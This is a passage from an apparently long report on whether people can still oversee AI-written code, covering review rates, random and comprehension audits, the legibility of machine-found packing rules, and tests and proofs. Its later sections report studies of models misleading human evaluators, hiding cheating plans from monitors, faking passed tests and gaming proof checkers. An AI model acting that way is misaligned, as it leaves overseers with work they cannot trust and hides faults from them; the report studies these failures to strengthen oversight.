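Review did not get faster. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 hours in 2026. The researchers conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human review. Late in the study, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI had reviewed them.

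This was a single, unusually enthusiastic company that set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. He and his colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry, and the strain on its reviewers may also be near the upper end.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. If weaker review had let in many more broken changes, engineers should have reverted a larger share of all changes. Instead, that share stayed flat or fell slightly.

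He and colleagues also checked whether developers were fixing AI-written changes instead of reverting them. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

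A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. If an agent opens a security hole that nobody has found yet, there is no revert. Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays flat, three times as many changes means three times as many reverts.

The revert rate also does not measure whether engineers understand the code, since they have no reason to revert a program that works, even if nobody can explain it. The result supports the view that overseers need not read the code, at least where faults show up quickly, but one would also expect it if people were steadily losing track of code that happened to work.

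### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 through June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024.

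Human review held up better here than at the company. People reviewed about 80% of merged changes that had no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The monthly review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

This gap depends on how one counts. Counting every pull request equally gives the busiest repositories the most influence, and by that count people had reviewed 62% of the AI changes and 80% of the others in February 2026. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of active contributors, the figures for that month were 75% and 76%, and there was no gap over the whole period. The gap in the equal count therefore probably came from a few very busy repositories that combined a lot of AI-written code with little review, rather than from reviewers in general letting AI changes through unreviewed.

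Human review rates were lowest for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, or about five every working day. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 24% by March 2026, although the later share was higher in repositories that had been active throughout. Over the study, these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The definition depends only on volume, so some of the accounts may be making routine updates that have nothing to do with AI. But an engineer who merged 70 pull requests a week, the figure reported for OpenAI's team, would reach 300 in little over a month.

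Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI changes and 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers were paying less attention. That is plausible, but their line counts include automatically generated files, and AI reviewers may now catch small problems before a person sees them. The decline in both groups also suggests that the amount of code matters more than who wrote a particular change, unless AI wrote many of the other changes too.

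### Reading only the risky parts

If people cannot read everything, they can choose what to read. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and keep track of which code people no longer look at.

Explicit code has an advantage over trained weights because a programming language can mark certain risks in the text. Rust requires operations that the compiler cannot check for memory errors to go inside a block labelled "unsafe". Sumner counts about 27,000 lines of this code in Bun. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 17 working days, but would need about two years to read all 780,000 lines.

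The label covers only one kind of risk, though. The line that failed to add a file to the list was ordinary Rust and needed no "unsafe" block. No language has a keyword to mark code that decides who may see a patient's records. A company can put such code in separate files and require a person to approve every change to them, but a change elsewhere can still affect what those files do. For example, if someone changes the function that standardizes user names so that it treats "Ann" and "ann" as the same person, one user may gain access to another's records without any change to the access rules.

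Someone also has to understand each change well enough to judge whether it is risky. If an AI makes that judgment, people won't review the risky changes it misses.

### What a sample can find

Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing changes at random. Suppose agents wrote 1,000 changes last quarter, that nobody understands 20 of them, and that auditors examine 50. The chance that the first one they pick is among the 980 that somebody understands is 980/1,000. For the second it is 979/999, and so on down to 931/951 for the fiftieth. Multiplying these fractions gives a 35% chance that the auditors miss all 20, so they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. For n audits among N changes, k of which nobody understands, the formula is

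```
chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Changes nobody understands | 50 audits among 1,000 changes | 50 audits among 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of them | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 2% of them | 65% | 64% |
| Just one | 5% | 0.5% |

The first two rows show why sampling is attractive when agents produce ten times as much code. Line-by-line review would need ten times as many readers, but auditors need hardly any more audits than before to find out whether a certain share of the work is not understood.

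As the last row shows, a random sample will almost certainly miss a danger that lies in a single change, such as one that disables a safety check, and the odds get worse as the volume grows. Sampling is a good way to find out whether a team is losing track of its code, but stopping a particular disaster requires people to read the risky parts. A sensible company would both sample its code and have people read those parts.

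The calculation also assumes that auditors always recognise when someone doesn't understand a change. If they did so only half the time, their chance of finding at least one of the 20 changes would fall from 65% to about 40%.

### Comprehension audits

An auditor who samples changes needs some way to tell whether anyone understands them. Bodkin and colleagues build on work by Lin and colleagues (2026), who propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight stops being meaningful. Lin and colleagues would test for it with regular checks in which people work without AI. They do not specify how an AI company should run these checks, and they do not make continued development depend on passing them. Comprehension audits are meant to fill both gaps.

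Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or a part of the system that runs experiments. It might include hundreds of pull requests. They would study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice. The contributors could use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them would have to give an adequate answer. The depth expected depends on the subject:

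| Understanding required | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design; how the implementation behaves; how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited (no more than is usual in the industry) | Internals of trained models and the root causes of their behaviour |

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the audit with a fictional example, which Claude drafted and they edited. Agents have written about 70% of a program that tests different ways of training a model and passes the best result on to other teams. People have reviewed every pull request, and the automated tests pass. The team leader explains the design well and adds that the program ignores any run that stops early. When asked to show where it does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs.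 A run that stopped early could win on results it never produced. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

The colleague could read the code once it was on the screen, but the team had wrongly predicted what the program would do. Reviewing pull requests one at a time had not revealed the error, but a second question did. The example is invented, so it cannot show how often real audits would find such errors.

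After grading, a team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. If it fails, the company must stop work on the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

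Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. They therefore want auditors to choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in output with few review comments.

### Objections to the audits

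The tiers prevent every team from failing just because nobody fully understands large neural networks, but they rest on the old assumption that people can understand the explicit parts. If agents write a training system full of rules that nobody can explain, the team responsible would fail an audit it would have passed if the same behaviour were stored in weights. A company might then have a reason to replace opaque code with a learned component, which would not make the system safer.

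Teams might also cram for the audit meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to judge what people understood when they approved the work. But late understanding is still much better for an overseer than none, because an engineer who learns how the program works the night before the audit can still find a fault in it.

The independence of the auditors is a more serious problem. Internal auditors may face pressure to approve a release, and external ones may depend on the company for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a separate board supervise the auditors, and they favour mandatory audits by auditors the company cannot choose. They concede that few organisations could do this work at present. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither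 promised to let these evaluators test what its staff understand.

Competition makes this harder, because a company that halts work after a failed audit may fall behind one that holds no audits. An engineer who cannot explain a system that a thousand agents built might also take the blame for her managers' decision. The proposal should help by forbidding retaliation and making executives responsible for correcting failures, but the engineer's colleagues in the meeting will still see that she could not answer.

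A more basic objection, from those who would trust the producer instead, is that human understanding may be unnecessary if AI reviewers are good enough. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that they are good enough, so the burden of proof lies with those who want to drop the requirement for human understanding. This reply is strong if AI reviewers miss the same things as the AI that wrote the code.

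Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is roughly 45 auditor-hours per audit. A careful reader could get through 9,000 to 18,000 lines in that time, so an audit saves time only when the work it covers is longer than that.

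The estimate leaves out the hours staff would spend learning their own systems well enough to pass, which would probably be the largest item. If engineers can learn enough from design records, experiments and good questions, they could keep up with far more code than they could read. If they have to read most of it, the gate will slow the agents to a few hundred lines an hour for each engineer. The pilot should therefore record how contributors learned what they know and how long it took.

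## Whether better performance costs legibility

A company could make comprehension audits easier to pass by telling its agents to write code that people can explain, but it would be less willing to do so if that code ran slower or wasted more resources. The best-documented test of this trade-off concerns two rules for packing items into bins that FunSearch produced in 2023 and Herrmann and Pallez later analyzed.

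### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing means fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next appears. A data centre faces a similar problem when it assigns jobs to machines. Nobody knows a quick way to find the best packing in every case, even when all the sizes are known in advance, so people rely on rules of thumb. A standard rule is Best Fit, which puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least space.

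FunSearch wrote its rules as scoring functions. The function gives a score to every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. For the first rule, c12, each bin held 150 units and the sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The score depends only on the gap, which is the space that would remain in the bin after the item went in:

| Gap | Score |
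|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of 50 arrives when three bins have 65, 120 and 150 units left. Placing it would leave gaps of 15, 70 and 100. Best Fit would choose the first bin. c12 gives that bin a score of 0.97 and the other two 0.99 each. Ties go to whichever bin comes first in the list, so c12 puts the item in the bin with 120 units left.

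c12's choice makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 would never be filled. If the first bin keeps its 65 units free, it can still take an item of 58 to 65, which would nearly fill it, or one of 20 to 43, which would leave room for another. About one item in ten is between 58 and 65, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the next 22 items will be in that range.

That helps only if enough items are still to come. With 500 items, c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, but with fewer than 90 it did worse.

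c12 is readable, and anyone with the table can predict what it will do. To explain it, a reader also has to know that no item is smaller than 20, which the code does not mention. Some of the code has no effect at all. An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so c12 never chooses a bin with a gap of 8 to 21, and it makes no difference whether such a gap scores 0.9 or 0.98. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the lines for five of the program's eleven cases could go. A reviewer who tried to find out why a gap of 12 scores 0.95 would be looking for a reason that doesn't exist.

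### Where reading stops being enough

FunSearch produced the second rule, c14, for bins of 100 units and a different mix of sizes, a Weibull distribution in which the average item is about 40 and only about 8% of items are smaller than 20. In simplified form, the program has three steps:

```
score = (b - c)^2 / s + b^2 / s^2 + b^2 / s^3
if b > s: score = -score
score = score - (score of the previous bin in the list)
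```

Here s is the size of the item, b is the space left in the bin, and c is the capacity of an empty bin. The formula looks arbitrary, but its first two steps together give an exact fit a positive score and every other bin a negative one. Among those other bins, fuller ones almost always score lower. If the program ended there, it would use an exact fit when it had one and otherwise open a new bin.

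The third step makes each bin's score depend on its neighbour's. This is where Herrmann and Pallez found that they could no longer interpret the rule from its code alone. The effect is easy to see with an item of 50 and three bins that have 60, 90 and 100 units left:

| Order of the bins in the list | Scores after two steps | Final scores | The item goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 100 | −33.5, −5.3, −4.1 | −33.5, 28.2, 1.2 | the bin with 90 left |
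| 90, 60, 100 | −5.3, −33.5, −4.1 | −5.3, −28.2, 29.4 | the empty bin |

Both rows have the same item and the same bins, but the bins are listed in a different order, and the program opens a new bin only in the second row. With three bins, a person can work this out on a calculator. But during a long run, many bins are open, and their contents and order depend on every earlier step.

Herrmann and Pallez therefore studied c14's behavior. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of Worst Fit, which puts an item into the open bin with the most space. The decisions often matched. When they differed, c14 had usually opened a new bin where Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. They summarized c14 as a rule that uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise follows Worst Fit if the gap would be more than 20, and otherwise opens a new bin.

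The number 20 appears nowhere in c14's code. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that they analyzed c14 no differently than they would have analyzed a complete black box. They also concede that the summary differs noticeably from what c14 does. The summary is wrong about the second row of the table, where it would use the bin with 90 units left.

### A simpler rule that does slightly better

c12 and c14 look nothing alike, but Herrmann and Pallez noticed that both avoid gaps too large to be a good fit and too small to use later. They turned this into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

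1. If the item fits into some bin with a gap of no more than a, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, use a bin where the gap would be above b.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For step 2, they tried several ways of choosing among the bins. In the first problem, taking the first suitable bin in the list worked best, with a = 5 and b = 24. In the second, taking the bin with the most space worked best, with a = 1 and b = 21.

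| Average saving in bins compared with Best Fit | Sizes 20 to 100 | Weibull sizes |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's rule | about 2.0% (c12) | about 3.3% (c14) |
| Two-number rule | 2.7% | 3.4% |

Several other pairs of numbers did about as well, so the choice of 24 rather than 23 for b needs no explanation. All the experiments, including the search for good values, ran in a few minutes on a laptop. FunSearch and its successors needed thousands or millions of calls to a language model.

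The difference was larger when the sizes came from other uniform and Weibull distributions. FunSearch's rules did badly on these, and on one of them c14's results were too poor to fit on the chart. The two-number rule kept its advantage only because Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of a and b each time. With fixed values, it is as specialised as the others.

The rule can also fail, because it needs many items and few small ones. If many small items arrive and then stop, it leaves space in every bin that nothing will fill, and with a capacity of 150 and b = 24 it may use up to about 19% more bins than necessary. An overseer can check in advance whether a warehouse or data centre meets these two conditions. With c14, she would probably learn of them only when the bins started to run out.

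### Whether the opacity was avoidable

In this case, people gave up no performance by choosing the legible rule. Its margin over c14 is so small that careful tuning might account for it, but even a tie would mean that c14's strange third step did not improve performance. A later system, EoH, produced a different formula for the Weibull problem, which Herrmann and Pallez also found hard to explain. Its results were within a fraction of a percent of c14's, so the two opaque formulas and the simple rule performed almost equally well.

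However, Herrmann and Pallez found the simple rule only after FunSearch had shown that Best Fit could be beaten. They admit that knowing this may have helped them, and they also had two machine-written rules to study. A team that insisted on legible code from the start might have stayed with Best Fit and used 2 or 3% more bins.

The work also needed scheduling experts, many failed experiments and someone willing to do it. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on its packing rules. Most later work on the problem used machines to search for better rules. The opacity was avoidable in the sense that a clear rule existed, but nobody found that rule for almost two years.

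The problem may have been unusually easy. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these mixes of sizes and suspect that nobody had thought them important. Where specialists have spent decades improving a method, as with sorting or matrix multiplication, a machine's advantage is less likely to come from a simple rule that everyone overlooked.

### When people found the reason

People have sometimes explained what a machine found even when it was optimizing for performance. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, searched for shorter sorting routines in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor carries out. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) report that one routine sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version they knew of.

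The program can do without the missing instruction because of an earlier step. When it needs the smallest of three numbers A, B and C, that step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B must be the smallest of all three. Few people could spot this in the assembly code, but anyone can follow it once someone has pointed it out.

Reading the programs FunSearch wrote also helped its developers with the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold without any three lying on a line. One of the developers, Alex Novikov, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the team noticed symmetries in the code of some high-scoring programs, then had FunSearch look only for symmetric solutions of a related problem. The developers only needed to recognise a pattern in the code, not understand a whole program.

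*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a case that took more work. Williamson and his colleagues studied the network of all arrangements of n cards in a row, where two arrangements are connected if swapping two cards turns one into the other. They were looking for the largest hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a square or cube, inside this network. An obvious way to build one is to divide the cards into pairs and either swap each pair or leave it alone. This gives one dimension per pair, or two dimensions for four cards, but a search of small cases shows that four cards allow a hypercube of four dimensions.

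The team had AlphaEvolve write programs that build hypercubes, and scored each program on its average result for n from 10 to 50. Overnight it found one that did much better than anything they had seen. They did not understand why it worked, so they tried to "decompile" it into something with human meaning. After several days they had a natural construction whose dimension grows roughly as n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Williamson adds that AlphaEvolve does less well on many other problems.

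People explained these results more fully than c14 probably because the results are exact. The shortcut in AlphaDev's routine works for any three numbers as long as B is no larger than C, so the reason it works must lie in the program's logic. c14 is only good on average, for one mix of sizes, and part of the reason lies in data that is not in the code. A different formula would have done as well, so c14's particular form may have no explanation. The mathematicians also had a strong motive to look for explanations, since an unexplained construction is of limited use to them, while a company that saves 3% of its bins may be satisfied without one.

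Some rules for messy practical problems are still easy to explain. *AlphaEvolve*, the 2025 paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues that introduced the system, prints a rule it found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
cpu   = processor time the job needs / processor time free
mem   = memory the job needs / memory free
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
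```

The last two terms add up to 2 when the job would take the same share of the machine's free processor time and free memory, and to more than 2 when the shares differ. A job that would take half of each scores −3, while one that would take 10% of the processor time and 90% of the memory scores about −10. The rule therefore avoids machines that the job would leave with idle processors but no memory. Google reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide, and named interpretability as one reason for preferring the rule to a neural network.

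### When the reason is still missing

The same paper reports that AlphaEvolve made a kernel about 32% faster. A kernel is a small routine that a processor runs very many times, and this one does part of the calculation inside a language model. AlphaEvolve edited an intermediate version of the code generated by a compiler, which people do not normally write or change by hand. Google's experts confirmed that the new version gives correct results, but the paper does not explain how the individual edits make it faster.

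Kernels may well be optimised without anyone explaining why the changes work. Their speed depends on details of the chip, such as how long data takes to arrive from memory, and timing a kernel is enough to show that a change worked. An engineer at Google may still know exactly why this kernel is fast, but companies rarely publish such explanations, so published papers are a poor guide to how much optimised code nobody understands.

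Interviews give a better idea of how hard it is to follow such a search. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers, all proficient at reading code, to explore a finished search with 50 programs. Participants consistently said they could not tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. Two found the model's short descriptions of each change most helpful, once they noticed them. A co-author with long experience of the software used to paste programs into ChatGPT and ask for the idea behind them.

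Liang and colleagues then built an interface that shows these ideas and lets people compare programs. In a test with 12 participants, the interface improved their understanding of the search. But a model's explanation for a change may not be why the score rose. Someone using such an interface to read c14's search might have found a plausible purpose for subtracting the neighbour's score and still been unable to predict the gap of about 20.

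### When explanations improve the code

Explanations can also help the search itself. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic through its network. The rule sends small demands along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. It works well until a few large demands have to share a bottleneck with many small ones. The small demands then take the capacity first and leave too little for the large ones.

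FunSearch normally scores a program on its average result over a random sample, which can hide rare failures of this kind. Karimi and colleagues instead gave the model inputs on which the rule did badly, along with an explanation of how the best solution differed. They also divided the difficult inputs into five groups and had the model write a separate rule for each. One of these rules allocates capacity to the largest demands first, and the reason for doing so is obvious.

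They measured how far each method fell short of the best possible routing, as a percentage of the original rule's worst shortfall:

| | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% |
| With difficult inputs, explanations and separate rules | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The new rules ran about as fast as the original. In a separate test of a single step, the model improved the rule most when it received suggestions based on an explanation of why the rule failed, and less when it received only the difficult inputs.

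The test network had only 20 nodes. The full comparison also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed. The explanations were themselves approximate. Karimi and colleagues note that existing tools can explain the failures of a rule described mathematically, but cannot analyse code written by a language model. Five special rules may also be harder to oversee than one general rule, even if each is clear, because someone has to know when each applies.

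### Measuring the price

One can estimate how much performance people must give up for legibility by plotting many programs for the same task by performance and simplicity. Nobody has a reason to use a program if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The remaining programs form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which people can gain simplicity only by giving up performance. The slope of the frontier shows how much performance they give up for a given gain in simplicity.

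In bin packing, for example, Best Fit is on the frontier because it is the simplest rule, and the two-number rule is there because it saves the most bins. c12 is not on the frontier, since the two-number rule is simpler and saves more bins. But until Herrmann and Pallez found the two-number rule, c12 would have seemed to be on the frontier, and choosing a simpler rule would have seemed to require 2% more bins. This method therefore gives only an upper limit on the performance lost by choosing a simpler program, because the plot cannot include simple programs that nobody has thought of.

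Wang and colleagues drew such frontiers for the AlphaEvolve programs that predict moves in rock-paper-scissors. Their measure of complexity, Halstead effort, comes from counting a program's operators (such as "if" and "=") and operands (names and values):

```
volume     = (all operators + all operands) × log2(distinct operators + distinct operands)
difficulty = (distinct operators ÷ 2) × (all operands ÷ distinct operands)
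effort     = volume × difficulty
```

The two-line thermostat at the start of the report contains six operators, four of them distinct, and eight operands, six of them distinct. This gives it a volume of 46.5, a difficulty of 2.67 and an effort of 124.

For each player, Wang and colleagues chose a simple program that scored less than 0.005 below the best one, where the score was roughly the probability a program gave to the moves the player actually made. Random guessing scores 0.333, and the program they chose for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so the loss was at most about 3% of its advantage over guessing. A simple program could score this close to the best because many programs of very different complexity predicted almost equally well.

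AlphaEvolve's best programs also predicted the moves of people and of one small language model about as well as a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next. They predicted the moves of the other three language models better than the network did. Wang and colleagues think the network was fitted too closely to the games it learned from.

The simple programs all tracked the opponent's past moves. The program for human players counted only how often the opponent had chosen each move, while those for the two Gemini models also recorded what the opponent tended to play after each move. The program for GPT 5.1 looked back two moves. These differences could help explain why the three models won more often than people did, and they would be very hard to read from the weights of a network.

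But Halstead effort is only a rough measure of how hard a program is for people to understand. Renaming "temperature" and "heating" to x1 and x2 in the thermostat leaves the effort at 124. Replacing 19 and 21 with a single threshold of 20 raises it to 142 because the formula counts a repeated value as a source of difficulty, though most readers would find the result simpler. The measure also does not reflect that c14's short third step causes most of the trouble. A better test would be to have people predict what each program does, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

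### Training a model to be legible

If opacity often improves performance only a little, developers might train models to avoid it. Two experiments from 2024 suggest that this can work, depending on how the training rewards the model.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from a less optimised model.

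They then changed the training into a game with two roles for the large model and one for a much smaller model:

1. The small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model, as a "helpful" prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

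As training progressed, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier and no human checkers. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a gap that the paper calls a "legibility tax". Unlike in c14, making solutions clearer did reduce performance here, at least with this method of training.

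Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the more usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a stand-in for their judgement predicts they would. People had a few minutes to decide whether each program the model wrote was correct. Training did not make the programs correct more often, but the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

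Although the researchers had not asked for deception, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. The size of the effect may be different in a company today, because the models were small even for 2024 and the evaluators had little time, although reviewers who approve hundreds of changes a month are also short of time.

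The two methods differ in what earns a reward. Kirchner's helpful prover earned reward only for solutions that were both correct and convincing, and the verifier kept learning from solutions that had fooled it. In Wen's experiment, evaluators' approval was enough to earn reward, so the model could earn more by exploiting what they missed. A company that rewards agents for pull requests that engineers merge is closer to Wen's experiment, unless it also finds out which merged changes were wrong.

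Later work at OpenAI found a similar danger in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model could often detect the cheating because the first had written down its plan. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning its plan.

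Code has an advantage over a model's notes because a program must contain whatever it does, while the notes can omit the model's intention. Training could make the program's behaviour hard to notice in the code, as Wen's results suggest, but a verifier that keeps learning can search the full text.

Program search is a good place to try this, because it already measures performance separately from anyone's opinion. Developers could score each candidate on the number of bins it saves and on how often a reader who has studied it correctly predicts where the next item will go. The reader could be a small language model for most candidates and a person for the best few, to keep costs down. I expect c12 to do well on this test and c14 probably to do badly, which would push the search toward dropping the step that subtracts the neighbour's score.

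## Whether tests and proofs can replace reading

It is hard to predict where the packing rule c14 will put the next item, but it can never overfill a bin, because the surrounding program offers it only bins with enough room. An overseer might approve a component she does not understand if tests or a mathematical proof establish what she needs to know about it. But someone first has to write a specification of what the component must do, and the overseer then has to judge that specification instead of the code.

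### What each of them establishes

A test runs the component on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the thermostat from the start of the report, tests might check that the heating comes on at 18 degrees, goes off at 22, and stays as it was at 20. The two-line thermostat passes these tests, but so does a program that contains only the answers for 18, 20 and 22 degrees and does nothing at any other temperature. The version that adjusts its own thresholds also passes if those thresholds haven't moved far.

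A machine-checked proof covers every input the specification allows. The specification consists of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which must hold after the function runs. The proof derives the postconditions from the code, and a program checks every step. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, the author supplies the steps. In Dafny and Verus (which works on Rust programs), the author adds hints and an automatic solver fills in most of the rest.

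A proof can settle questions that are hard to settle by reading. Suppose a landlord insists that the heating must never run when the thermostat reads more than 25 degrees. No one can prove this for the self-adjusting version, because 41 spells of heating in a row, each shorter than the one before, would raise the upper threshold from 21 degrees to 25.1. A tester would probably never try such a sequence. If a programmer stops both thresholds from rising once the upper one reaches 25, the proof succeeds for every possible history. The overseer still cannot predict what the thermostat will do from the room's temperature, but she knows it will never run the heating when it reads more than 25 degrees.

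### The sorting example

Specifications can be harder to write than they look, because a program can meet one without doing the intended task. For example, an obvious specification for a sorting function is that no element of the output is greater than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since it has no elements to be out of order, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. A proof checker would rightly accept both.

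The specification must therefore also require the output to have the same elements as the input. "The same" needs care as well. If it means only that the same values appear in both lists, a function may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to count them:

```
for every position i except the last:  output[i] <= output[i+1]
for every value x:  count of x in output = count of x in input
```

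For a list of numbers, these two lines determine the output completely. An overseer who understands them can accept a sorting routine as obscure as AlphaDev's without reading it. Few components are this easy to specify, and even these two lines don't limit how long the routine can run. A function that tried every possible arrangement until it found the right one would satisfy both lines, but with 30 numbers it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

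Weak specifications also occur in practice. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt another team's system for generating verified code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things like whether they would finish but not whether their answers were right. The original team had not promised more than this, since their system checked answers against sample results when the program ran. But a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would probably conclude that nearly all the programs were correct.

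Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, in which at least one of a function's postconditions must refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, but a specification can easily be too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so the function passes even though it returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

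### Code that passes its tests

Most AI-written code comes with tests but no proof. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked whether passing tests was enough for the people who maintain the software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code without being told who had written them. The changes attempted to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues, each with tests.

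Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Verbose or unconventional code may do no immediate harm, but it is harder for people to follow, which the tests did not measure.

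The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) looked only at whether code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was correct. They wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues. About a quarter of the model's changes that passed every hidden test gave a wrong result on some other input.

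An agent may also fit its code to the tests or rewrite the tests, as StrongDM's team found. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that some agents pretend that tests have passed. Agents try similar tricks with proofs. According to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), they tell the checker to assume something false, from which anything follows, or replace a postcondition with "true". But software can detect the tricks with proofs, or prevent them by locking the specification, whereas a program written to fit particular tests may look ordinary.

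Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. Tests are most convincing when there are many of them and they existed before the code, as in the translation of Bun.

### What AI can prove, and how long the proofs are

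In "vericoding", as Bursuc and colleagues call it, a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the code and the proof. They tested nine models on thousands of tasks, most of which asked for a single function. The models usually had five attempts at each task:

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
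| Lean | 18% | 27% |

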